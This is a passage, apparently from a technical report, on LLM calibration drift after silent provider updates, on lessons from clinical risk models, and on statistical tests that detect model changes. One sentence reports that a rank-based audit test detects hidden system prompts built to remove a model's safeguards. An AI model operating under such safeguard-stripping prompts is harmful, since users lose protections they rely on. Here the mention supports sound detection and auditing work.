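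Quantization, or rounding the weights, tends to hurt both confidence estimates and accuracy, rather than confidence alone. Yang and colleagues compared 4-bit versions of eight open models with the full-precision originals on nine datasets. With four standard quantization methods, expected calibration error (ECE) was worse in 58% to 67% of the combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy was worse in 76% to 85%. By this count, checking accuracy would have revealed a decline more often than checking ECE.

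The damage varies a lot. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised ECE from 0.182 to 0.332 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.240 to 0.284 in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Confidence in the chosen answers held up while accuracy dropped. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence usually changed little, with larger drops for particular pairs of model and task. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) even found better calibration after quantization in some models that process both images and text.

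Deployers can't use these studies to predict how a given host's rounding will affect a given model, and most of the studies tested models far smaller than the ones deployers buy. But the studies do suggest checking the questions where the original model was already unsure. According to earlier research summarised in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), rounding does the most harm on those questions, which are also the ones for which a deployer most needs a confidence score.

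Changes to the prompt give cleaner evidence because researchers can hold the answers fixed. In Kim and Kang's experiment, when only the question came before the answer, the average confidence score was below accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. When the prompt asked for a guess and a probability, the average score was above accuracy in all 20. The average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed which answers scored highest as well as the overall level of the scores. Most of the change came from the instruction itself, and moving the word "Answer:" to a different place in the conversation made little difference.

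Those were token probabilities, and the confidence percentages that models state seem steadier. Xia and colleagues found that these percentages changed little when they reworded the question prompt, and somewhat more when they reworded the request for confidence. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable.

An instruction about confidence can still change stated percentages a lot. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) added a warning to the prompts of ten commercial models that they had been consistently overconfident in the past. Calibration error fell for all ten. GPT-4.1's calibration error fell from 11.2% to 4.0%, while its accuracy fell by half a point, which was not statistically significant. Hsiao wrote these prompts himself, but if a provider added a similar line to the hidden instructions of a finished product, users would have no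 obvious way to know why the percentages had dropped.

### Are newer models better calibrated?

Many deployers would welcome an update if newer models were reliably better at judging their own answers, and the best recent models do score well. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the answers could be known only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, ahead of their predecessors from the same companies and just ahead of a human volunteer with internet access, who scored 0.105.

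Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, also had the worst score at 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Google's previous generation did better. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, so its result doesn't show that Google's models got worse in general, but it does show that judging by release date is risky when a new model is also smaller. Within each generation of a company's models, the larger model scored better.

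Reasoning effort also affected the Brier score, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. A provider that quietly lowered the default effort could therefore make confidence estimates worse without changing the weights. But the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so some of these differences may reflect how many questions each model got right.

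Hsiao's comparison, from September 2026, measures accuracy and calibration separately. Ten models judged whether 2,700 statements were supported by a source text and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported statements, and a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group. The last column gives the same calibration error measured with the warning about overconfidence.

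| Model | Balanced accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| o1 | 80.6% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 17.7% | 12.9% |
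| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1% | 11.9% |

A company that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 would have seen the same balanced accuracy but a calibration error more than 50% higher. Google's models improved on both measures. Calibration error rose slightly with each Claude Sonnet release, but the increases are too small to mean much, because the measured effects of Hsiao's prompts on calibration error shifted by up to 1.6 points when he repeated some of the tests with different statements. Even the direction of the change from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 depends on the prompt, since Sonnet 4.5 was better calibrated with the warning in place.

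When Hsiao asked GPT models to rate summaries, however, each new generation's stated scores agreed better with human experts' ratings. So a model can get better at ranking outputs while its percentages become less accurate as probabilities.

In a smaller study of more recent models, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six of them 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but only 83% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. Among the answers it gave a confidence of 90 or more, the average confidence was 94.5 and 95% were right. The automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format, so GPT-5.6 Sol's true overconfidence may be smaller. Sánchez didn't test earlier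 versions of either model, so the results can't show whether an update helped or hurt.

A better reputation therefore doesn't guarantee that a new release is better calibrated. AI systems that grade other models' work are just as unpredictable when updated. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that a new version could be harsher, more lenient or barely able to tell good work from bad.

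### Evidence from real silent updates

All the calibration results above come from announced releases or from changes the researchers made themselves. Apparently, no published study has measured a model's calibration before and after a real silent update.

The closest case is a suspected update to a model whose version name was pinned. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which gpt-4o-2024-08-06 evaluated the work of AI agents. In May 2026, a measure of the coupling between evaluator and agents averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, with the same protocol and model name, it was exactly zero in all eight. A silent update could explain the change, but so could a fault in how the experiment sent requests or read the replies, so the paper goes too far in calling an update the only plausible explanation. The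 experiment also measured the evaluator's behaviour, not its calibration.

Direct evidence is lacking partly because measuring the effect of a silent update requires the old model's answers and confidence scores on questions with known answers. Someone must have saved these before the provider replaced the model.

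## What has medicine learned from risk models that go out of date?

Hospitals have the kind of record that researchers lack for silent updates: years of saved predictions, together with what later happened to the patients. The predictions come from clinical risk models, which calculate the probability of an outcome, such as death after surgery, from facts about a patient. According to Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, these are typically regression models. A common form is

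logit(risk) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or a blood test result, and each β is a weight that the developers fitted to data from past patients. β₀ sets the baseline risk. Developers usually fit the weights once, and the equation stays the same until someone revises it.

### Why a fixed equation ages

Suppose surgery becomes safer and every patient's odds of dying halve. The correct β₀ falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, but the equation still uses the old value. A patient with a calculated risk of 10% now has a true risk of about 5.3%. The equation still ranks patients correctly because everyone's odds fell by the same factor. Calibration therefore gets worse, while discrimination hardly changes.

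Something similar happened to EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, EuroSCORE's average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The overestimate grew from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, yet the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

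The estimates rose partly because surgeons were operating on older patients and on more people with a recent heart attack. Better anaesthesia and aftercare lowered the death rate, but they may also have raised the predicted rate by making surgeons more willing to take such patients.

EuroSCORE II appeared in 2012, about 13 years after the original. Researchers have recently developed EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate the estimates again, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*.

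Hospitals also change how they measure and record things. Jenkins and colleagues cite nine real examples in which a new way of measuring a predictor caused miscalibration. Measuring a predictor more carefully can even make predictions worse, because the developers fitted the model's weights to less careful measurements. A model can also be out of date on its first day of use. If an outcome became steadily more common over the five years of data used to build the model, the model will be calibrated to the middle of that period.

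The hardest problem is that doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 30% risk of dying under usual care. The warning leads doctors to treat them earlier, which saves a third of those who would have died. Now 20 die instead of 30, and the model appears to overestimate risk. If the hospital lowers the prediction to 20% and doctors then treat fewer of these patients early, deaths go back up. As Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues point out, nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention.

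### How fast hospital models drift

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, compared how well different kinds of model perform over time. They trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. All seven kept their discrimination, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but came to overestimate risk. The main reason seems to be that kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%.

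The overestimates grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in two machine-learning models, a random forest and a neural network. In her thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) also tested models of death within 30 days of admission. There, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest, so regression doesn't always drift badly.

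Those researchers applied their models to past records, whereas Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation, for 18 to 24 months each. Nobody changed the models, inputs or decision thresholds during that time. The table compares each system's calibration slope (ideally 1) and AUROC before deployment, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

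| System | Slope before | Slope, first 6 months | Slope later | AUROC before | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| D: risk from scans | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

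System A's later intercept was −0.36. If Kopanitsa fitted it together with the slope of 0.71, the system overestimated the risk of deteriorating for some patients and underestimated it for others. Patients given a 50% risk would really have had a risk of about 41%, and patients given 5% would have had about 8%.

In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened before discrimination did. Within six months, their calibration slopes had fallen well outside the original 95% confidence intervals, while their AUROCs had barely changed. The evidence is weaker for the other two systems, whose early slopes were still within the range of chance variation. System D is closer to the opposite case, because its AUROC fell more than any other system's while its slope declined least. A hospital that monitored only calibration would have underestimated the problem with D.

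Some of the early decline may also have been a sudden drop rather than drift, because going live meant switching from historical data to the data available at the moment of prediction. The switch can't easily explain why every slope kept falling after the first six months.

The decline correlated much more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. In system A, for example, the standardised association with the calibration slope was −0.42 for missing inputs and only −0.05 for patient demographics. These are correlations, but they make sense, because a model that uses a recent blood test has less information when the laboratory hasn't reported the result yet.

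Hospital data can also change suddenly. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, one sepsis model produced 43% more alerts and had to be temporarily switched off (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging algorithmic bias*).

A change in diagnosis codes can do similar damage. In October 2015, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched from the ICD-9 standard to its successor, ICD-10. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues trained a neural network on the hospital's intensive-care records from 2008–2010 to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.729 on other patients from those years, 0.578 on patients from 2014–2016 and 0.525, barely better than chance, on patients from 2017–2019. The training records contained no ICD-10 codes. When the researchers trained the network without any diagnosis codes, its AUROC fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. The codes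 had therefore added very little at first, and relying on them had made the model fragile. Discrimination collapsed in this case, so a hospital can't assume that only calibration will fail.

### Epic's sepsis model

The closest medical parallel to a deployer using a provider's model is a proprietary sepsis model sold by Epic, which makes electronic record systems for hospitals. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

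*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported, and calibration was poor. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis, based on the study's counts.

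Epic and the University of Michigan team disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a team member who said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A vendor and a customer can therefore both measure performance honestly and get very different results because they use different labels. The same could happen if a language-model provider published calibration figures based on exam questions and a hospital applied them to billing codes.

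The Michigan study covers less than a year and can't show whether the model had ever worked well there, although people often cite it as a warning about models going stale. Results from other places suggest that performance depends heavily on location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of Epic's first model found AUROCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. The Michigan study's more useful lesson for deployers is that Michigan could find the problem using only the model's scores and its own record of which patients had sepsis, without seeing inside the model.

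Epic later replaced the first version of the model, a regression with fixed weights. Version 2, released in November 2022, is a set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data, with a different definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The difference between these and the earlier 0.63 doesn't measure how much the update helped, because the hospitals were different. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were likely to be false.

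### Few hospitals update their models

Most hospitals have done little about drift despite knowing about it. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 37 articles describing 56 models in clinical use. Only seven of the models (13%) had been updated, and those seven came from four articles. Four of the updates were recalibrations, two removed predictors, and one article didn't describe its update. Developers had checked calibration for only 18 of the 56 models (32%) when they built them, so most of the others had no baseline for detecting drift.

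The true share of updated models may be higher than 13%, because an article that announces a new model can't report later updates, and the review excluded models that predict when an event will happen rather than whether it will. The well-known QRISK models of heart disease risk, for example, are updated every year, according to Jenkins and colleagues. Still, a hospital that never rechecks its own frozen equation probably won't recheck a language model it believes is frozen.

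### When the model changes and the world doesn't

In nearly all these cases, the model stayed the same while patients, treatments or records changed, usually over months or years. A silent update changes the model itself, often all at once, while customers may be asking the same questions as the day before.

Clinical risk models also differ from language models in what their probabilities refer to. Whether a heart patient survives doesn't depend on which equation the hospital uses, unless the prediction affects treatment. A language model's confidence usually refers to whether its own answer is right, and an update can change that answer.

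Medicine's most basic lesson for deployers of language models is that they have to measure calibration directly, because it can worsen while ranking or accuracy stays steady. The Epic case suggests that they should measure it on their own cases, with their own definition of a right answer.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues also concluded that hospitals should update models in response to rapid drift, rather than only once or twice a year on a schedule. This matters even more for silent updates. In the example of the company with a bar at 0.90, the update let 66 more wrong answers a day reach customers. If the company checked calibration every 90 days and the update came just after a check, nearly 6,000 extra wrong answers would reach customers before the next one. Waiting three months would do much less harm at a hospital with system A's gradual drift.

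Other habits from medicine would mislead a deployer:

- **Watching the inputs.** Missing and late data gave early warning in Kopanitsa's hospital systems. A silent update leaves the inputs exactly as they were, so a company could monitor its customers' questions perfectly and see nothing. It would have to look at the model's outputs.
- **Extending the trend.** EuroSCORE's overestimates grew in one direction for a decade, so a hospital could reasonably have guessed that next year's would be at least as large. A provider can make a model more confident on Thursday and restore the old one on Monday.
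- **Blending old data with new.** Jenkins and colleagues describe models that adapt continuously and gradually "forget" older patients. This works if last year's patients still resemble this year's. After a provider replaces a model, the old model's confidence scores may be a poor guide to the new one's, and a method that forgets them slowly will keep applying the wrong correction for a while.
- **Expecting calibration to fail first.** In medicine it often does, because better care can lower everyone's risk together and leave the ranking alone. An update has no particular reason to preserve the ranking, and in the company's case it didn't.

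Acting on predictions also causes a problem for the company, but in a different form. Its staff check only answers with confidence below 0.90, so it routinely gets labels only for those. After the update, all the extra errors are among the unchecked answers, and the labelled answers look slightly better than before. A doctor's treatment changes the outcome, whereas the company's threshold only hides it, so the company can fix the problem by checking a random sample of its high-confidence answers.

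Deployers can also check a model faster than hospitals can. To learn whether a risk model still works for today's patients, a hospital has to wait for their outcomes. In Kopanitsa's study, the wait was one to three days for system A and two to eight weeks for system C. A deployer who suspects an update can rerun an old set of questions, compare the model's answers with existing labels, and could have the result the same day.

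### When both change

Real deployments won't always keep the two kinds of change apart. A company may launch a new product, and so receive new kinds of questions, in the same week that its provider updates the model. Let G(m, q) be overconfidence, or mean confidence minus accuracy, for model m on questions q, and let 0 and 1 mark before and after. The total change is then

G(m₁, q₁) − G(m₀, q₀) = [G(m₁, q₀) − G(m₀, q₀)] + [G(m₁, q₁) − G(m₁, q₀)]

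The first bracket is the effect of the update on the old questions. The company can estimate it by running the new model on an audit set, a fixed collection of labelled questions, if the set resembles the company's old traffic and the company saved the old model's results. The second bracket is the effect of the new questions on the new model, and estimating it requires newly labelled cases.

Suppose overconfidence on the audit set was 0 before the update and 0.05 after it, and overconfidence on the new questions is 0.08. The update then accounts for 0.05 of that and the new questions for the other 0.03. The company can't tell whether the new questions would have raised the old model's overconfidence as much, unless the provider still offers that model.

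The two changes can also cancel out. If the new questions are easier, overconfidence on current traffic might be 0 even though the update added 0.05 to overconfidence on the old questions. This is realistic, because Michael and colleagues found that models tend to be less overconfident on easy questions. The company would see good calibration until the hard questions came back.

Audit sets also go out of date, because the right answers can change. Suppose a hospital in Boston had built an audit set in September 2015 from discharge letters and their ICD-9 billing codes. A month later, a model that had correctly switched to ICD-10 would have been marked wrong on nearly every letter, and the hospital might have blamed the model rather than the change in codes.

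Davis, Dorn and colleagues used data from 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals to study what can happen when a model and its patients both change over a long period. They trained models of death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery on 2013 data, and updated them whenever they detected, using a drift detector, that calibration had worsened for patients as a whole. Over ten years they recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times, at irregular intervals.

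The updates affected overall performance more than the gaps in performance between men and women or between Black and white patients. When those gaps were already changing, updates sometimes closed them and sometimes widened them. An AI provider's update could likewise improve average calibration while making it worse for one language or type of question, so deployers should check the groups that matter to them separately. These checks require many labeled examples. The researchers' first test set had about 34,000 operations, but fewer than one patient in ten was a woman, and the estimates for women were very uncertain.

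## How can an outsider tell that a model has changed?

Labelled examples are expensive, so few deployers can afford to rerun a large audit every hour. They can use cheaper tests to decide when an audit is worth running. These tests need no labels because they check only whether a model's outputs have changed, not whether they are right.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The deployer sends the same prompts to a model at two different times and so has one sample of replies from before a suspected change and one from after it. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the old model gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the new one. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

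P(y | x) = Q(y | x), for every test prompt x and every reply y

A test rejects the hypothesis that the model is unchanged if the two samples differ by more than chance can easily explain. Its false-alarm rate is how often it rejects that hypothesis when nothing has changed, and its power is how often it detects a real change.

### Why the same request gets different replies

The two samples will differ even if the provider has changed nothing. One reason is deliberate. A model computes a logit z for each possible next token and then usually picks a token at random, with probability

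P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which many APIs let the user set. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. As T approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, and a temperature of 0 means always choosing that token.

Identical requests can get different replies even at temperature 0, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and then 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model's logits come from very many such sums, so the order of the additions can change them slightly.

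A server processes requests in batches, which grow when other customers keep it busy. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which can change the result. The same batch can give the same result every time, but a user can't control which batch a request lands in. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded in 2025 that changes in batch size are the main reason nearly all served models are unpredictable. Willison (2025) quotes their finding, which applies to ordinary processors and Google's TPUs as well as to graphics chips (GPUs). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also attributes the variation to batch size when a model runs on a single GPU. Large providers spread requests over many machines, which adds variation.

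The differences can be large. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared the outputs of several API services with those of their own copies of two open models, always choosing the most likely token. Over 100 queries, the outputs never matched exactly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much accuracy varies when only the serving setup changes. On AIME competition problems, the standard deviation reached 8.4 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, but only 1.9 points for an ordinary model of the same size. Reasoning models write much longer replies, which probably gives small differences more chances to grow.

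A deployer has to compare distributions of outputs, because one changed reply, or even a modest drop in a benchmark score, is weak evidence that the model has changed.

### Comparing sampled text

Model equality testing needs only text. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia, ten times each on average, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens per reply. The test then measures how similar the replies to the same prompt are. One simple measure is the share of positions at which two replies have the same token. Counting only identical replies would not work, because a sample this small may contain none.

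The test combines these similarities into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (mean k between two old replies) + (mean k between two new replies) − 2 × (mean k between an old and a new reply)

Suppose two old replies agree at 24% of positions on average, as do two new replies, but an old and a new reply agree at only 18%. The MMD is then 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12. If the model had not changed, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to 0.

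A permutation test can show whether an MMD of 0.12 is too large to be chance. The deployer pools the old and new replies, splits them at random into two groups and computes the MMD again. After 1,000 random splits, the share that gave an MMD of at least 0.12 is the p-value. If the p-value is below, say, 0.05, the deployer concludes that the model has changed, accepting a false-alarm rate of 5%.

With that false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (altered to put a hidden statistical mark in their text). It was much weaker when the model differed only in using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. It always detected a swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75% for some pairs. An audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than $1.

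Cai and colleagues got worse results from the same method. It detected quantization less than 20% of the time in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It did better on two models with 70 billion, but was no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized version. Missing such a mixture is a problem even when the provider isn't trying to hide the change, because a provider may move customers to a new version gradually.

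### Tracking log probabilities

A sampled token shows only which candidate won a random draw. Log probabilities show how likely each candidate was, so a deployer needs far fewer requests. In the form that Chauvin and colleagues evaluated in the laboratory, the test works as follows:

1. Send the letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the top candidates (5 to 20 of them, depending on the provider). Collect ten results from before the suspected change and ten from after it.
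2. If a candidate is missing from one result, give it the lowest log probability in that result.
3. Average each candidate's log probability over the ten old results and over the ten new ones.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, and average these differences to get the test statistic S.
5. Shuffle the 20 results many times to find how often chance alone produces an S at least as large.

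For example, suppose three candidates had average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.60 and −3.00 before, and −0.62, −1.42 and −3.30 after. Then S = (0.12 + 0.18 + 0.30)/3 = 0.20. The shuffling is necessary because whether 0.20 is large depends on how much the log probabilities normally fluctuate on that endpoint. When the researchers monitored commercial endpoints, they computed S from adjacent windows of 24 hourly results and compared it with the endpoint's recent values instead of shuffling.

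To measure how sensitive the test is, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The smallest change was a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that the test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and model equality testing 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring of one endpoint cost $0.14 a year with log probability tracking and $146 with model equality testing. A set of 100 algebra questions, which needs labels unlike the other two methods, scored 0.878 and cost $332 a year.

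Changes made with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, were hard to detect with all the methods. On one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step. But 256 LoRA steps changed them about as much as one ordinary step, so the test should detect longer training more easily, such as the 10,000 examples per task in Shihab and colleagues' experiments on coverage.

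The bigger obstacle is access, since only 23% of the reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned log probabilities.

### Prompts with two tied answers

In their follow-up study, Chauvin and colleagues nearly matched that sensitivity using text alone. They used border inputs, which are prompts where two or more candidates for the first output token are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely.

When a prompt has two plausible first tokens whose logits differ by γ, the leading token has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−γ/T)) at temperature T. If the tokens are tied, each appears half the time. An update that raises one logit by 0.1 increases that token's probability to only 52.5% at a temperature of 1, and a deployer would need about 3,000 replies to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, the same update increases the probability to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough.

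If one token is clearly the most likely reply to a prompt, a test at low temperature can't detect a small update, because the model gives the same reply before and after it. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches 0, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test goes to infinity for almost any small change if the top tokens are tied, and to zero if there is a single top token.

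Rounding produces exact ties between tokens, which would otherwise be extremely rare, and fluctuations between batches can change which of the nearly tied tokens the model returns. To find border inputs, a deployer sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. On most endpoints this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 73% to 78% had at least one border input, depending on how many prompts the researchers tried and whether they counted models that could only answer after reasoning.

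The deployer then records 50 replies to each border input and later compares them with a few new ones. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any token appears in one sample but not in the other. If nothing has changed and k tokens are equally likely, the probability of a false alarm on one prompt is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of old and new replies. With two tied tokens, 50 old replies and 3 new ones, the first term is practically zero and the second is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. The 25% is easy to check, since three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time.

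Applying this rule to more prompts increases the chance of a false alarm. With five prompts, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead computed the total variation distance for each prompt (half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares) and averaged the distances over five prompts.

Suppose the old replies to every prompt were split evenly between two tokens. Three new replies that split two to one are at a distance of 1/6 from the old ones, and three identical replies are at a distance of 1/2. The average over five prompts reaches 1/2 only if all three new replies match on every prompt. An update that breaks all five ties always produces this result, but it happens by chance only about once in 1,000 tests (0.25⁵). Hourly testing would still give eight or nine false alarms a year, so a deployer should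 wait for an alarm to repeat before acting on it.

In lab tests on nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters, border inputs detected changes with an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Model equality testing at temperature 0 reached only 0.61 at the same cost, and reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

| Method | Access needed | Laboratory AUC | Cost per endpoint per year |
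|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing, temperature 1 | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Model equality testing, temperature 0 | Text | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The first and last rows come from the earlier study and the other two from the follow-up, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.915 means little. The two lowest prices also cover different amounts of testing. Judging by the token counts, $0.14 pays for one log probability request an hour, so collecting ten new results takes ten hours, while $2.20 pays for 15 requests an hour, enough for a complete test each hour. A complete log probability test every hour would cost about $1.40. Either amount is trivial for a company that sends 1,000 questions a day to a commercial model, so it should choose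 between the two methods based on the access it has.

### Current models and repeated tests

Commercial models are far larger than the ones in these experiments. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested 16 newer models, including gpt-6-luna and claude-sonnet-5.5. They built their test to catch resellers that serve a different model from the one they advertise. The test prompts the model to choose repeatedly from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Even when told to choose at random, models pick some options more often than others, and this pattern differs from model to model. The test compares the replies with a stored record from a trusted endpoint. A deployer could instead compare them with its own record from last month.

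Each question gives a separate p-value, and the test merges them with a formula in which one very small p-value counts for a lot:

p = 1/2 − arctan(t)/π, where t is the mean of tan((1/2 − pⱼ)π)

If one of five questions has a p-value of 0.001 and the others have 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, so a change that affects only one question can still raise an alarm. With five questions and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairs of models. It cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models for which the researchers estimated the price. These were all swaps of one model for another, so the results don't show how well the test would detect a light update to the same model.

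Regular monitoring can also produce many false alarms. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5%, run every hour, would raise about 438 a year. Stability Monitor, the system described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by accumulating evidence over successive tests and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold. It typically sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts the replies into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content. In trials on a model that the researchers hosted themselves, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

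### Comparing a host with the original

A deployer that compares a model's current outputs only with its earlier ones won't notice if the host was serving the wrong model from the start. If the model has open weights, the deployer can run a trusted copy and compare its outputs with the host's. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints differed from the Llama weights Meta had published.

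*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a host's model matches a trusted copy. For each of 100 prompts, the test takes one reply from the host and 100 from the trusted copy. It scores each reply by how high its tokens rank in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, then ranks the host's reply among the other 100 by score. If the models are the same, the host's reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts its percentile ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. Percentile ranks that bunch together indicate that the models differ.

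The test reliably detected hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards. On ordinary conversations, it was better than MMD at detecting 4-bit quantization in all three models tested. Neither method reliably detected 8-bit quantization. Because the test sends each prompt only once, it also looks like ordinary use. However, the deployer needs hardware that can run the model, and can't use the test on closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude.

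### What an alarm means

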